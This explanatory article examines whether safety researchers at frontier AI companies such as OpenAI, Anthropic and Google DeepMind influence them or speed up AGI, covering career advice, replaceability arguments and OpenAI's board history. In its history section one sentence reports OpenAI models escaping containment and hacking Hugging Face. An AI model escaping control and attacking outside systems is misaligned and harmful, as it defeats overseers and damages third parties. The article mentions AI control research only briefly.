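# Safety Researchers Inside Frontier AI Companies: Their Influence and Their Effect on the Pace of AGI Development

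## Safety researchers inside the companies that build advanced AI

Safety researchers at frontier AI companies work to make advanced AI systems less likely to cause serious harm. A frontier company, or lab, trains AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the leading examples. All three are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work.

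Many of these researchers took their jobs because they think advanced AI could cause a catastrophe and hoped to change how the companies handle that risk. The inside strategy is to take such a job, or help someone else get one, in order to influence the company. Supporters credit it with safer models and more careful company policy. Critics say it has mainly sped up the companies' progress toward AGI.

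### Safety research and capabilities research

Capabilities research is meant to make AI systems able to do more, while safety research is meant to make them less likely to cause serious harm. A single project can serve both purposes.

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) sorted the company's projects into three groups. "Capabilities" covered work that makes a model better at tasks in general, such as building more efficient language models. "Alignment science" covered checking whether a model behaves as its makers intend, for instance through interpretability, the study of a model's internal computations. "Alignment capabilities" covered new training methods that make models more helpful, honest and harmless, where capabilities and alignment research overlap.

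Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the standard example of overlap between safety research and product development. People judge a model's answers, and training then adjusts the model to produce more answers of the kind they judged helpful. Researchers developed RLHF as a safety technique for getting a model to do what people want, but it also makes the model a better product. Anthropic acknowledged that people in the AI safety community often debate whether RLHF "really" was safety research, but the company believed it was, because later safety methods built on it.

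Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, found no clear boundary between safety research and capabilities research. They collected 80 papers on safe AI development that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. The largest share, 39 percent, was work on human feedback, which includes RLHF and has obvious commercial use. Interpretability made up 24 percent. Only one paper built "model organisms", small deliberate demonstrations of deception or other worrying behavior, and none dealt with controlling a model that its developer does not trust. The sample leaves out unpublished work, and a company has more reason to withhold a result if a rival could use it to build a better model, so the true share of dual-purpose work may well be higher.

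The overlap also appears on Anthropic's *Alignment* page, which describes a safety team that tests models for dangerous behavior, develops training methods, and works out the "persona" of Claude, the company's commercial assistant.

### How many people do safety work

Safety staff are hard to count because the boundary between safety work and other work is blurred. The best recent figure comes from Olson's (2026) Bloomberg column of March 18, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, which Mint also ran as *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?* The labs had declined to give Olson numbers, so she asked Glass.ai, a London business-intelligence firm, to search LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles. Glass.ai identified 373 people working full time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI. That is a little over 3 percent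 of the more than 11,000 people the four companies employed.

Anthropic accounted for 119 of the 373. Observer's *The 14 Executives Now Driving Anthropic’s Future After Its Labs Buildout* (2026) reported that the company had roughly 2,300 employees at the end of 2025, so the 119 made up about 5 percent of its staff. The percentage is rough because the two counts are some months apart and Anthropic was growing fast.

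The estimate could be too high or too low. Glass.ai counted broadly, including fellows on temporary contracts and participants in bug bounties, which reward people for reporting flaws. It also included people working on everyday harms, such as chatbots that worsen a user's psychosis, alongside those working on catastrophic risk. But a search of public profiles misses people. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all called the numbers too low and again gave none of their own. Anthropic said that safety was part of all its key teams and that 119 "materially understates" the number of staff whose daily work is reducing risk.

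The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, grades AI companies in its *AI Safety Index* (2026). A survey for the index asked companies how many technical staff worked on each safety team. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta named teams but gave no figures. The Chinese company Z.ai answered "10+" for a team that works on immediate product safety.

The 3 percent figure also compares safety staff with all employees, including sales staff. In *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, Denain and Hutcheson (2026) found that sales and related posts made up 31 percent of Anthropic's open roles in early March 2026 and 28 percent of OpenAI's. Research roles made up 12 percent at Anthropic and 7 percent at OpenAI. They warn that job advertisements are not staff counts, but the figures suggest that researchers of any kind are a minority at these companies. The ratio of safety staff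 to capabilities researchers would therefore be higher than 3 percent.

### Why people join and why companies hire them

*Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023), a guide from the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, gives the usual reasons for joining. Employees can work with stronger models and more computing power than outsiders can get, and they are close to the people who write and apply the company's safety rules. The guide treats influence over the company's culture or decisions as a bonus that probably should not be a big reason to take a job. It also warns that most jobs at these companies speed up AI development, whatever the employee intends.

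Companies gain scarce skills by employing safety researchers. Axios' *Help wanted* (2026) reported in July that labs wanted to strengthen their safety teams as models grew more powerful, and that OpenAI was offering a base salary of $295,000 to $445,000 for a researcher on biological and chemical risks. Delaney and colleagues add that companies also have commercial motives, because a good safety record attracts customers and talent, safety research can help a company comply with regulation, and some of it makes the product more useful. Fortune (2025) likewise credited Anthropic's commitment to safety with drawing some top engineers.

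Sincere concern is also a motive. Delaney and colleagues note that reducing large-scale risks was an important reason for founding all three leading companies, though they expect profit to weigh more as the sums grow. Hiring safety researchers is weak evidence of a company's motives, because a worried executive and a cynical one could hire the same researcher at the same salary. How the company responds when the researcher's advice would cost it money is better evidence.

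### From DeepMind to the present

DeepMind began in London in 2010, and Google bought it in 2014. Musk and Sam Altman co-founded OpenAI the following year, partly in response to that purchase. According to Mint, they presented Google's ownership of DeepMind as dangerous corporate control of AI and promised to build AI that would "benefit humanity". In 2017 the grantmaker Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI a grant that came with a seat on its board.

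Some of the people most worried about AI also helped advance it. In 2019 several OpenAI researchers worked out scaling laws, which describe how a model improves predictably as it grows and trains on more data. The same team led the training of GPT-3, which Anthropic has called arguably the first modern large language model. Members of that team founded Anthropic in 2021, after Dario Amodei and others left OpenAI, saying it had become too commercial. People have disagreed ever since about whether a safety-minded company at the frontier restrains its rivals or spurs them on.

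OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and investment in the industry surged. In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with another of its AI groups to form Google DeepMind. OpenAI announced a "Superalignment" team that year and promised it 20 percent of the company's computing power. Anthropic published a responsible scaling policy, a set of rules tying the development of stronger models to stronger safeguards, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within a year or so. By mid-2024 OpenAI had dissolved the Superalignment team. Both of the team's leaders had left the company, and one, Jan Leike, had joined Anthropic.

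By the summer of 2026, the Future of Life Institute had judged that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models approached certain danger lines. In July, OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had escaped containment and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, resigned in September and accused Anthropic and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. According to The Irish Times' *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), some AI workers then urged top executives to pause development until proper safeguards existed. Altman told staff that OpenAI was willing to slow down alongside rival labs, and Amodei published an essay calling for a slower pace. In late November, Nolan's *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (2026) described Anthropic as a $1 trillion public company that was losing allies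 in the safety movement that helped create it.

### Influence, slower development and lower risk

People arguing about the inside strategy often conflate three outcomes, each of which can happen without the other two. An insider has influence if the company does something it would not have done without them. Development slows if a given level of capability arrives later than it otherwise would have. Risk falls if serious harm becomes less likely.

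*Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) reported that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had scrapped a planned $25 million donation to a pro-AI political group that some of the company's researchers had openly criticized. Staff also said they had helped move OpenAI from resisting regulation toward working with state lawmakers. An OpenAI spokesperson said instead that what the company sees in its own technology ultimately drives its policy positions. Even if the staff are right about their influence, dropping a donation does not delay the training of any model, and it makes the world safer only if it leads to better laws or better politicians.

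Delay can come from outside the companies. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered the suspension of Anthropic's Fable 5 model within days of its public release, citing national security. Because the model was already finished, the order slowed release more than development. An electricity shortage that held up every lab's next large training run for a year would slow development itself, without any influence from insiders. It would not necessarily reduce risk, because chip factories would keep working in the meantime. When the power came back, the labs might have far more computing hardware waiting and might advance much faster than they would have without the delay, leaving less time to study each new generation of models. 80,000 Hours discusses this possibility, which is usually called a hardware overhang.

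Safety work can lower risk without changing management's decisions or the pace of development. For example, a security engineer at a frontier company might stop a criminal group from stealing a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model and let whoever has them run it. This would make the world somewhat safer, but the engineer would only be doing an assigned job, and the company would train its next model on the same date as before.

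### Counterfactuals and replaceability in one hiring decision

All three outcomes involve a comparison with the counterfactual, which is what would have happened without the person, grant or company. The effect of a single hire, for example, depends heavily on what would have happened without that hire.

The Decoder's *OpenAI safety researcher joins Anthropic's alignment team* describes Andrea Vallone's move to Anthropic, where she reports to Leike. At OpenAI she had founded a research team and led its work on how models should respond to users in emotional distress. Only part of what she does at Anthropic can be credited to the move, because without it she would have kept working on safety at OpenAI, and Anthropic might have given the post to someone else.

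Suppose a company can choose between two candidates for a safety post. The stronger would do 10 units of useful safety work there, and the runner-up would do 8. Replaceability is the degree to which someone else would have done the same work anyway, and here it is high because most of the work would get done with either candidate. From the company's side, choosing the stronger candidate adds 2 units.

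A hire's overall effect depends on what both candidates would do. Suppose the stronger candidate would do 10 units of work at the company or 5 in another job, and the runner-up would do 8 or 4. Hiring the stronger candidate gives a total of 10 plus 4, or 14, and hiring the runner-up gives 8 plus 5, or 13, so choosing the stronger candidate adds 1 unit. If there were no acceptable runner-up and the post would otherwise stay empty, the same hire would add 5 units, because the candidate would do 10 at the company and 5 elsewhere.

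Some people also use replaceability to defend taking jobs that speed up AI, arguing that someone else would take the job if they turned it down. 80,000 Hours finds this argument weak. A job offer is some evidence that the person will do the work better than the next candidate, which makes taking the job worse if the work is harmful. High salaries and fast hiring suggest that the companies are short of talent, so one more willing recruit means more work gets done overall. The argument also applies to any good the employee does, since someone else might have done that too.

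## The case for working inside, premise by premise

The usual case for joining a frontier company in order to reduce the risk of catastrophe has four premises:

1. A few companies will probably build AGI whatever any one researcher does.
2. The choices people make inside those companies will affect how dangerous it is.
3. Safety-minded staff can change some of those choices.
4. What those staff add to the speed of development is small, or someone else would have added it anyway, or the good they do outweighs it.

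The case for working inside depends on different premises for different jobs. A researcher whose methods are used directly in training a model needs little power over executives, whereas an engineer who builds larger models and hopes to argue for caution needs a lot.

### Whether AGI will come regardless

Competition is the main reason to think so. Several well-funded companies are trying to build AGI, so if one researcher leaves, or even if one company stops, the others carry on. Neel Nanda, who leads a research team at Google DeepMind, said in a discussion of 80,000 Hours' advice that Meta would not stop if his employer did.

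*Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith 2025) rests even more on this premise. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher, studied AI risk at Open Philanthropy for almost seven years before taking a job helping to design the character of Anthropic's Claude. He thinks AI has at least a 10% chance of destroying humanity's future. He also thinks the medical and economic benefits of superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, do not justify that risk given how little anyone knows about making it safe. The only viable justification he sees for trying to build it is that someone else will build it anyway.

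One objection is that the premise may hold for each researcher individually but not for all of them together. If hundreds of leading researchers refused to do the work, or governments enforced a halt, AGI might come much later. Carlsmith considers a version of this objection in which the AI race is a prisoner's dilemma, where each company gains by pressing ahead but all would be better off if all held back. Under some decision theories, an agent should follow the policy it would want everyone who reasons as it does to follow, which here might mean dropping out. Carlsmith replies that some companies say they will press ahead whatever anyone else does, so their choices do not depend on reasoning like his.

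That reply is a decent answer to the demand that one company stop alone. It is a weaker argument for a worried researcher to join one, since the researcher could instead work for an enforced worldwide halt, which Carlsmith supports. He answers that most plans for a halt only gain time for safety research, so someone has to do the research. He also thinks insiders can help bring about a halt by publishing evidence of danger and supporting regulation. Altman's offer in September 2026 to slow down alongside rivals suggests that the pace may be less fixed than the premise implies, though he gave up little by making it.

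### Whether choices inside the companies matter

80,000 Hours lists things that a careful company at the frontier could do and an outsider mostly could not. The company could test its newest models for danger, warn others about what it found, and share safety techniques with competitors. It could also use early, fairly safe AI systems to do safety research and monitor other systems, which 80,000 Hours calls defensive deployment. Carlsmith adds that at the right moment a company could switch most of its effort to having AI do alignment research. But he is wary of any story in which Anthropic cripples its business to do such things.

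His own job, helping to write the document that sets out how Claude should behave, is an example of a smaller choice. He concedes that most of the risk of human extinction probably comes from AI systems that disobey such documents. Writing a rule against taking over the world is easy compared with getting a model to follow it. He still thinks the work is worth trying, because a model could also do great harm by obeying badly written instructions and the document affects what powerful people can use the model for.

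There are two main reasons to doubt that these choices matter much. The first is that commercial pressure pushes all the companies toward similar behavior, as 80,000 Hours acknowledges, and one company's caution helps less if the most reckless company sets the pace. The second is that perhaps nobody knows how to make AGI safe, in which case a somewhat more careful company would fail too. Carlsmith partly agrees with the second reason. He describes the best plan he knows of as either getting lucky or getting AI systems to solve the problem, and says no company has a plan that a prudent civilization would accept.

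How much weight to give the second doubt depends on how likely someone thinks disaster is. Benjamin Todd, the founder of 80,000 Hours, said in *Your Biggest Lever*, a May 2026 interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, that this drives much of the disagreement about working at the labs. People who think alignment research has almost no hope of working see an indefinite pause as the only option, and work at the labs as useless or worse. People who think AI cannot be stopped, but will probably turn out all right, are much keener to join the labs and improve the odds.

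### Whether staff can change those choices

Anthropic's responsible scaling policy is a commonly cited example of influence. 80,000 Hours says it "seems to have influenced" OpenAI and Google DeepMind to write similar policies, so the people who drafted it may have changed practice at three companies. The order of events is consistent with this but does not prove it, since OpenAI and Google DeepMind faced many of the same pressures as Anthropic.

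A more modest version of the premise, called "ten people on the inside", holds that even a few worried employees at a careless company could do a lot of good. The podcast's host, Nathan Labenz, believed it came from Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety. Todd explained that precautions have diminishing returns. The first few often require few resources and remove a good deal of risk, so a company can become noticeably safer while remaining far from safe. The same employees could also warn others if something went badly wrong. But Todd doubted that many people could do this for long. He said that those who disagree with a company's mission tend to quit within a couple of years, and that nearly everyone who was especially concerned about safety had already left OpenAI.

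80,000 Hours also has doubts about persuasion. It says that internal complaints, whistleblowing and resignations will probably make no difference in many cases and could backfire. An employee who argues badly for caution may convince colleagues that the case for caution is weak.

But much safety work does not require winning arguments with executives. An outside researcher who finds a better way to detect deception has to publish it and hope that someone at a company reads it, believes it, and adapts it to the company's own systems. Any of these steps can fail, and all of them take time. An inside researcher can test the method on an unreleased model and take the results to the people training it, with help from a manager whose job includes getting the work used. This faster route matters more if AGI is only a few years away, because outside ideas have less time to spread.

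There are other reasons to do safety research inside:

- The extra computing power lets researchers run many more small experiments as well as a few large ones.
- Skilled colleagues are close at hand, and some of what they know never leaves the company.
- Seeing how a frontier model comes together helps a researcher judge which dangers are realistic.
- The pay can fund riskier work later.

There are also reasons to stay outside:

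- Many people want these jobs, so a new recruit may add little.
- Most recruits spend their time advancing a research program that someone else chose.
- Companies may restrict what staff publish, whom they work with and what they say in public.
- The company may use the work as good publicity, and the researcher's own views may drift toward those of colleagues.
- Independent groups can contradict a company's account of its own model, which employees can rarely do in public.

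Outsiders have also started important lines of research. Redwood Research helped pioneer AI control, the study of how to get useful work from a model that might be trying to undermine its overseers. The company papers that Delaney and colleagues collected include none on this subject.

The advantage of being inside therefore depends on the project. Labenz thought it was larger for alignment than for interpretability. New kinds of bad behavior can appear suddenly in a new generation of models, so researchers working on an older public model may miss them. Interpretability is at such an early stage that researchers can still learn a lot from models anyone can download.

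### What eleven experts said about speeding up AI

The most disputed of the four premises is that insiders add little to the pace of AGI development, or that their good work makes up for what they add. For *Anonymous advice*, the nonprofit 80,000 Hours asked 22 well-informed people whether someone worried about AI should take a job that advances its capabilities. It chose people it knew disagreed and published the 11 replies without names.

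Three respondents were close to a flat no. One argued that some safety problems take many years of sequential work. Suppose humanity has five years between inventing AGI and someone using it to destroy everything, and a key safety problem takes 20 years to solve without AGI to study, or 10 years with it. If progress simply adds up, five years with AGI solves half of the problem, and the other half needs ten years of work beforehand. Capabilities research shortens the time available for that earlier work. Another respondent argued that a few top researchers account for a large share of all progress, so one who moves from capabilities to safety both slows capabilities and speeds up safety.

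At the other end, one respondent thought people concerned about AI worry too much about speeding it up, because a single engineer's effect is usually small and easy to outweigh. A second roughly estimated that one more person would add about an hour and a half of progress per year. About 6,000 authors attended NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2021, so if all contributed equally, one more would add about 1/6,000 to the field. This second respondent expected the benefits of having a safety-minded person in the field to be much larger, and said that much of the good safety researchers do comes from influencing colleagues.

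The other replies attached conditions:

- One respondent was inclined to favor junior capabilities jobs for learning, provided the person kept friends who worried about AI. For someone who wanted to lobby from within, the same respondent favored only very senior jobs.
- Another cared less about the "capabilities" label than about whether the work removed a bottleneck to AGI, for example by making large models cheaper to train, and whether the company would publish it.
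- A third cared most about whether the leading labs could trust one another. This respondent would accept a capabilities job if the employee could honestly lower one lab's estimate that a rival would betray it by about 1 percent. A lab employee who stumbled on an idea that would bring AGI six months closer should probably keep it from the employer.

The 1/6,000 estimate depends heavily on whom one counts. In his interview, Todd put the number of people working to accelerate AI at about a million. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, on the 80,000 Hours podcast, counted only those pushing the frontier forward in ways he considers actively dangerous, and estimated hundreds or perhaps the low thousands. An average share is also a poor guide if talent is as concentrated as one respondent claimed. Todd put the number of people working on AI's largest risks in the thousands, so an average safety worker's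 contribution is small too. Neel Nanda would avoid this problem by asking how much a piece of work advances capabilities relative to safety.

### How 80,000 Hours changed its advice

80,000 Hours drew on the expert replies for *Should you work at a leading AI lab*, published in June 2023, and its recommendation was "it's complicated". 80,000 Hours judged that advancing AI capabilities was probably harmful overall, but that many such jobs, especially junior ones, would do no harm and might do good. It expected the skills and contacts to matter more than any direct effect for people early in their careers. It also thought OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic seemed "reasonably inclined towards safety", and listed the chance to shape a lab's governance and security among the main advantages of working there.

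That text was still online in May 2024 as 80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a leading AI company?*, with "lab" mostly changed to "company". The nonprofit decided that month to revise it and published the new version in August. 80,000 Hours explained that events since June 2023 had made it more concerned about these jobs. The revision described the OpenAI board's firing of Altman, his return after staff threatened to leave, and the departure of senior safety staff who said the company had not supported them.

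The nonprofit's recommendation was still "it's complicated", but its detailed advice became more cautious. It no longer listed influence on the company as a main advantage, only as a possible bonus. Its list of drawbacks now included a warning that money and social pressure can cloud an employee's judgment. In 2023 it had warned readers off a few kinds of work, such as marketing, fundraising and making training more efficient, unless they strongly trusted the lab. In 2024 it extended the warning to most jobs at these companies, including sales, design and human resources. It also added its reply to the replaceability argument and listed more places to work instead.

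The text had changed little by March 2026. 80,000 Hours had added a note on OpenAI's legal fight to end its nonprofit's direct control of the business, and links to Carlsmith's essay and the "ten people" argument. Its account of which companies lead the field still dated from summer 2024. Todd gave the same short answer in May 2026, but urged people to question their motives if they conclude that the most useful job is at a famous, fast-growing, high-paying company.

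80,000 Hours discloses one of its ties to the industry in a footnote. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded its largest funder, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, who owns equity in both Anthropic and OpenAI. The group's advice has also been criticized. One commenter on *80,000 Hours is producing AI in Context* said it had given the most ethically motivated people a "green light" to join companies, and had thereby weakened the independent role universities could have played in criticizing AI companies and advising governments. The 2024 revision does recommend universities and government institutes, but by then the nonprofit had been sending people toward the labs for years.

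### When someone else would do the job

Whether a replacement would do the same work depends on whether jobs or people are in short supply. Suppose an engineer would do 10 units of capabilities work a year at a company, and the runner-up for the job would do 8. If jobs are scarce and the runner-up would otherwise leave AI, the engineer adds only 2 units by accepting. If people are scarce and the runner-up would otherwise fill an empty post at a rival, the field gets 18 units if the engineer accepts and 8 if the engineer declines, so accepting adds the full 10.

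Junior safety posts attract many more good applicants than the companies can hire, so if one applicant turned down a job, someone else would often do most of the same good. But capabilities teams seem to be short of talent, so any harm a new hire does there is less likely to have happened without them. Experienced safety specialists are a partial exception, because many of the posts that need them are very hard to fill, according to 80,000 Hours.

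One form of the replaceability argument does favor taking the safety job. If a worried researcher turns it down, the company may hire someone who cares less about catastrophe. If the researcher then takes a scarce grant to work independently, another worried researcher goes without funding, so the safety field is no larger. The argument is weaker when outside groups have money but lack staff, which is closer to what Todd described in 2026. He said that METR, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, had about 20 useful projects it wanted to do but only enough people for two or three.

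A replacement may also differ in more than skill. A reader of the 80,000 Hours revision argued that a safety-minded engineer in a capabilities job might build AI more carefully, cooperate better with the safety team and raise concerns that the next candidate would not. 80,000 Hours still sees a strong common-sense moral case against doing work one believes is harmful, even if someone else would do it.

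### An alignment researcher, a security engineer and a pretraining engineer

Alignment research often speeds up development somewhat, because models that do what people want are more useful and attract more investment. The case for doing it therefore depends on its benefits outweighing that effect. 80,000 Hours guesses that they do for much alignment research, but admits that people disagree sharply about which projects qualify. Nanda says most good safety work advances capabilities in some sense, since an honest model is also a better product. But a researcher makes less difference on a project that would clearly improve the next product, because the company would probably do it anyway. The researcher adds most by doing work that has little commercial payoff or that the company would otherwise put off. Mowshowitz, a harsh critic of capabilities jobs, accepts safety jobs at labs if the work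 is real safety work and won't in effect become capabilities work.

The case for working inside is easier to make for a security engineer who protects model weights. 80,000 Hours guesses that securing powerful systems is good however responsible the company is, and the work does little to make the next model more capable. It could still speed up development if the company's rules forbid it to train or release a stronger model until security improves, because the engineer's work would remove that obstacle. One of the anonymous experts warned more generally that better safety can encourage a company to release a model it would otherwise have held back. But if the company would have relaxed its rules and gone ahead anyway, the engineer makes the model safer without bringing it forward. The company also has its own reasons to prevent theft and would fill the post anyway, so the engineer matters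 most when few people can do the work well.

The hardest choice to defend is working as a pretraining engineer with a plan to speak up later. Pretraining is the stage when a model learns from an enormous amount of data, and 80,000 Hours thinks scaling it up probably does more than any other work to bring AGI closer. The engineer therefore adds to the risk from the start, hoping for influence that may never come. Mowshowitz called taking such a job for experience or influence "indefensible and insane" for anyone who shares his view of the danger.

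The two usual defenses of the plan, that the engineer will gain influence and that someone else would do the work anyway, also conflict. One of the anonymous experts advised employees to spend at least 95 percent of their working time doing the job well, because criticism carries more weight from a high performer. But the better the engineer is at pretraining, the less plausible it is that someone else would have done the same work. An engineer who is easy to replace does little to speed up development but also has little influence. By the time executives would listen to an engineer, that engineer has probably sped up development a good deal.

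Speaking up is also hard to time. Companies may keep the most important information among senior staff, and someone who has blown the whistle once may not get access to it again. There may be no single moment when the danger becomes obvious, so the engineer can always find a reason to wait. A reader of the 2024 revision, who had represented about 100 colleagues in a pay dispute at a software company, described intimidating meetings with human resources afterward and learning to stay quiet. Todd suggests writing down in advance what would make you act, and sharing it with friends who will hold you to it. The pretraining engineer would do this before starting the job.

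## Formal authority: board seats and safety conditions

Formal authority is a legal right to make or block a decision. A director who can vote to dismiss the chief executive has it, unlike a safety researcher who can only give advice. This authority is less secure than it looks. Its holder does not have to persuade management, but the company still depends on its staff, investors and suppliers of computing power, and any of them can refuse to go along with a lawful decision.

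### Open Philanthropy's seat at OpenAI

In March 2017, Open Philanthropy (2017) announced a grant of $10 million a year for three years to OpenAI, then a nonprofit. Holden Karnofsky, the grantmaker's executive director, would join OpenAI's board and oversee its safety and governance work with one other director. Open Philanthropy expected most of the benefit to come from this partnership rather than the money.

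Open Philanthropy wanted to be close to an organization that was openly working toward transformative AI, was advancing the state of the art, and employed top researchers. It thought OpenAI and DeepMind fitted best. It expected such organizations to be essential for making technical safety research possible, making concern about AI risk respectable, and shaping policy if transformative AI seemed near. Open Philanthropy thought that if transformative AI arrived within 20 years, OpenAI was fairly likely to have far more influence than any group that worked only on reducing risk. It also found planning ten years ahead very hard, and thought a close relationship would be useful in more possible futures than a grant for one line of research.

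Karnofsky planned to visit about once a week. He expected to argue for alignment research, analysis of future policy problems, and high-quality basic research. He also had a single vote on the board.

Open Philanthropy set itself three questions for follow-up:

- Had the partnership led to concrete differences in what OpenAI did, or changed Open Philanthropy's own thinking?
- Was OpenAI still one of the few leading AI research groups?
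- How closely did the two organizations agree about the risks?

Renewal of the grant after three years would depend on whether OpenAI seemed to be a significant force for reducing risk, or whether Open Philanthropy's involvement was tangibly helping it become one. These tests were fairly lenient. Open Philanthropy could have answered yes to the opening question by learning something, even if OpenAI had changed nothing. None of the questions directly addressed whether the grant had sped up AI development.

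The announcement disclosed that Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, both OpenAI researchers at the time, were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Open Philanthropy had relied largely on its technical advisers in judging OpenAI and DeepMind to be the best fits, so people with a stake in that judgment may have helped make it.

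Little is public about what the seat achieved. Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder whose fortune largely funds Open Philanthropy, said he was unsure what he could legally share, but that in general terms Karnofsky had been "holding space for safety and governance concerns" and encouraging OpenAI's leaders to think about them. He described advocacy but named no decision that came out differently. Karnofsky later said in an interview that taking part in OpenAI's early decisions had been valuable, and that whether OpenAI was bad for the world was highly debatable.

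He left the board in 2021, citing a potential conflict of interest because Daniela Amodei, by then his wife, had helped found Anthropic. Open Philanthropy does not seem to have kept a right to fill the seat, although Helen Toner, who joined the board that year, had once worked there.

### What OpenAI would have done without the money

In an online discussion of the grant, Moskovitz put the chance that OpenAI would never have started without it at "effectively 0%", which is surely right, since OpenAI had already launched in 2015. After rereading messages from 2016 and talking to Karnofsky, he thought that without the grant OpenAI would most likely have run short of money sooner, and so would have raised funds and created its for-profit arm earlier than it did in 2019. Alternatively, its other early donors might have given more.

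Critics in the same discussion said the grant should be judged against a poorer or slower OpenAI. One argued that a board seat is a real concession, so OpenAI would have given one up only if its other ways of raising money were worse. Moskovitz answered that young organizations routinely give seats to major backers. As he remembered it, Sam Altman was inviting Open Philanthropy to join in, with no hard feelings if it declined, rather than selling a seat to close a deal. Moskovitz doubted that the grant had sped up AI at all and hoped it had slowed AI down.

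Another critic compared AI research to drawing balls from an urn, where each draw costs $1 million and has, say, a 1 percent chance of producing a model impressive enough to attract a huge investment. The value of the 30 draws bought by the $30 million grant depends on how many OpenAI could already afford. With $100 million from other sources, OpenAI would have about a 63 percent chance of at least one success, and the grant would raise that to 73 percent. With $1 billion, success would be almost certain without the grant, which would add almost nothing.

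Moskovitz called this a bad analogy. He had sat on the board of Vicarious, another AI company, and watched it raise several funding rounds on a good story and modest milestones. OpenAI needed only to raise $30 million, at any valuation, to keep going until it had a better model, not to produce one spectacular success worth $1 billion. In theory, it could also have called on the "up to $1B" its original funders had promised.

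Most of that promised billion never came. OpenAI said in 2024 that its nonprofit had raised less than $45 million from Elon Musk and a little over $90 million from everyone else. If those figures are right, Open Philanthropy supplied more than a fifth of the total, so its grant is harder to call trivial. OpenAI might still have replaced the money, because it had famous founders and rich supporters. The most plausible harm is that the grant spared OpenAI some months of fundraising or some cuts to its experiments. But if Moskovitz is right that the money postponed OpenAI's turn to commercial investors, it may also have postponed the much larger sums that followed.

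### Hoffman's objection: the price was endorsement

Soon after the announcement, Benjamin Hoffman (2017) argued in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive* that the low price was a bad sign. The $30 million grant was only 3 percent of the billion dollars OpenAI expected to have, so some people thought Open Philanthropy had got a bargain. Hoffman reasoned that if the money meant little to OpenAI, OpenAI must have been getting something else, most obviously Open Philanthropy's public support for it as a safety project. By his count, the grant was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined.

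One commenter objected that OpenAI already had funding, famous founders and all the talent it wanted, so it hardly needed a grantmaker's endorsement. Another could not think of anyone who had concluded from the grant that OpenAI must be serious about safety. Hoffman said he was less worried about people who already followed AI safety than about newcomers a year later, who would see that the field's main funder had backed OpenAI without criticizing it and would take this for a consensus.

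A third possibility was that the money did matter, because having a billion dollars in pledges is not the same as having the money. Hoffman answered that, if so, Open Philanthropy was substantially enlarging an organization he thought was making AI more dangerous. His argument leaves defenders of the grant to say either that the money helped OpenAI grow or that OpenAI took the deal for some other benefit. That benefit need not have been sinister, since OpenAI may simply have wanted Karnofsky's advice, but Hoffman pointed out that it could have had his advice without a donation or a board seat.

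Open Philanthropy also hoped that working with OpenAI would make safety research more respectable and create better careers for people who wanted to do it. Some of those careers would be at OpenAI, so the grant could also send researchers worried about safety to a company building AGI. One defender of the grant guessed that such researchers had brought advanced AI forward by six months to three years, far more than the money had, though he did not think the grant was responsible for most of them being there. If his guess is even roughly right, the grant's endorsement of OpenAI mattered more than the $30 million.

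### The dismissal and return of Sam Altman

OpenAI's board faced its greatest test in November 2023. By then OpenAI had a for-profit arm with outside investors, but the nonprofit's board still governed the whole organization. Three of the board's six members worked at the company. They were Altman, Greg Brockman and the chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever. The other three were outsiders with no equity in the company: Toner, the technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo, the head of the question-and-answer site Quora.

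On Friday, November 17, Sutskever and the three outside directors used their majority to dismiss Altman. OpenAI (2023) announced that he had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board", which had hindered its work. The board made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive. It also removed Brockman as chairman but expected him to stay as an employee.

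Brockman quit the same day, according to TheWrap's *OpenAI Leadership Shakeup as President Quits After CEO Sam Altman’s Removal*. SiliconANGLE's *AI coup* (2023) cited a report that three more people had left, including Jakub Pachocki, the director of research. Microsoft, which had invested billions of dollars in OpenAI and helped supply its computing power, told O'Brien (2023) of the Associated Press that it remained committed to Murati and her team.

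Investors had little formal power to object to Altman's dismissal. According to Fortune (2023), the venture firms had no board seats and no control, and the dismissal surprised them. Tiger Global and Sequoia Capital still spent the weekend negotiating behind the scenes to bring him back.

The board could not keep the support of the people it appointed to run the company. *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Murati pushed for Altman's return while she was running the company. On November 19 the board replaced her with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video site Twitch. Shear threatened to resign unless the directors gave him evidence of Altman's wrongdoing. Meanwhile, nearly all of OpenAI's employees signed a letter threatening to follow Altman to Microsoft.

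OpenAI agreed on November 21 to bring Altman back. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. D'Angelo stayed, and Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, and Larry Summers, a former US treasury secretary, joined him. Altman regained his seat the following March.

The directors kept their legal power throughout, but they gave way on the dismissal because using that power further might have left them governing a company with no staff. They had also weakened their position by explaining so little about the dismissal. Employees, investors and an interim chief executive had to choose between backing a leader they knew and accepting an accusation without details. A fuller explanation might have kept some of them on the board's side.

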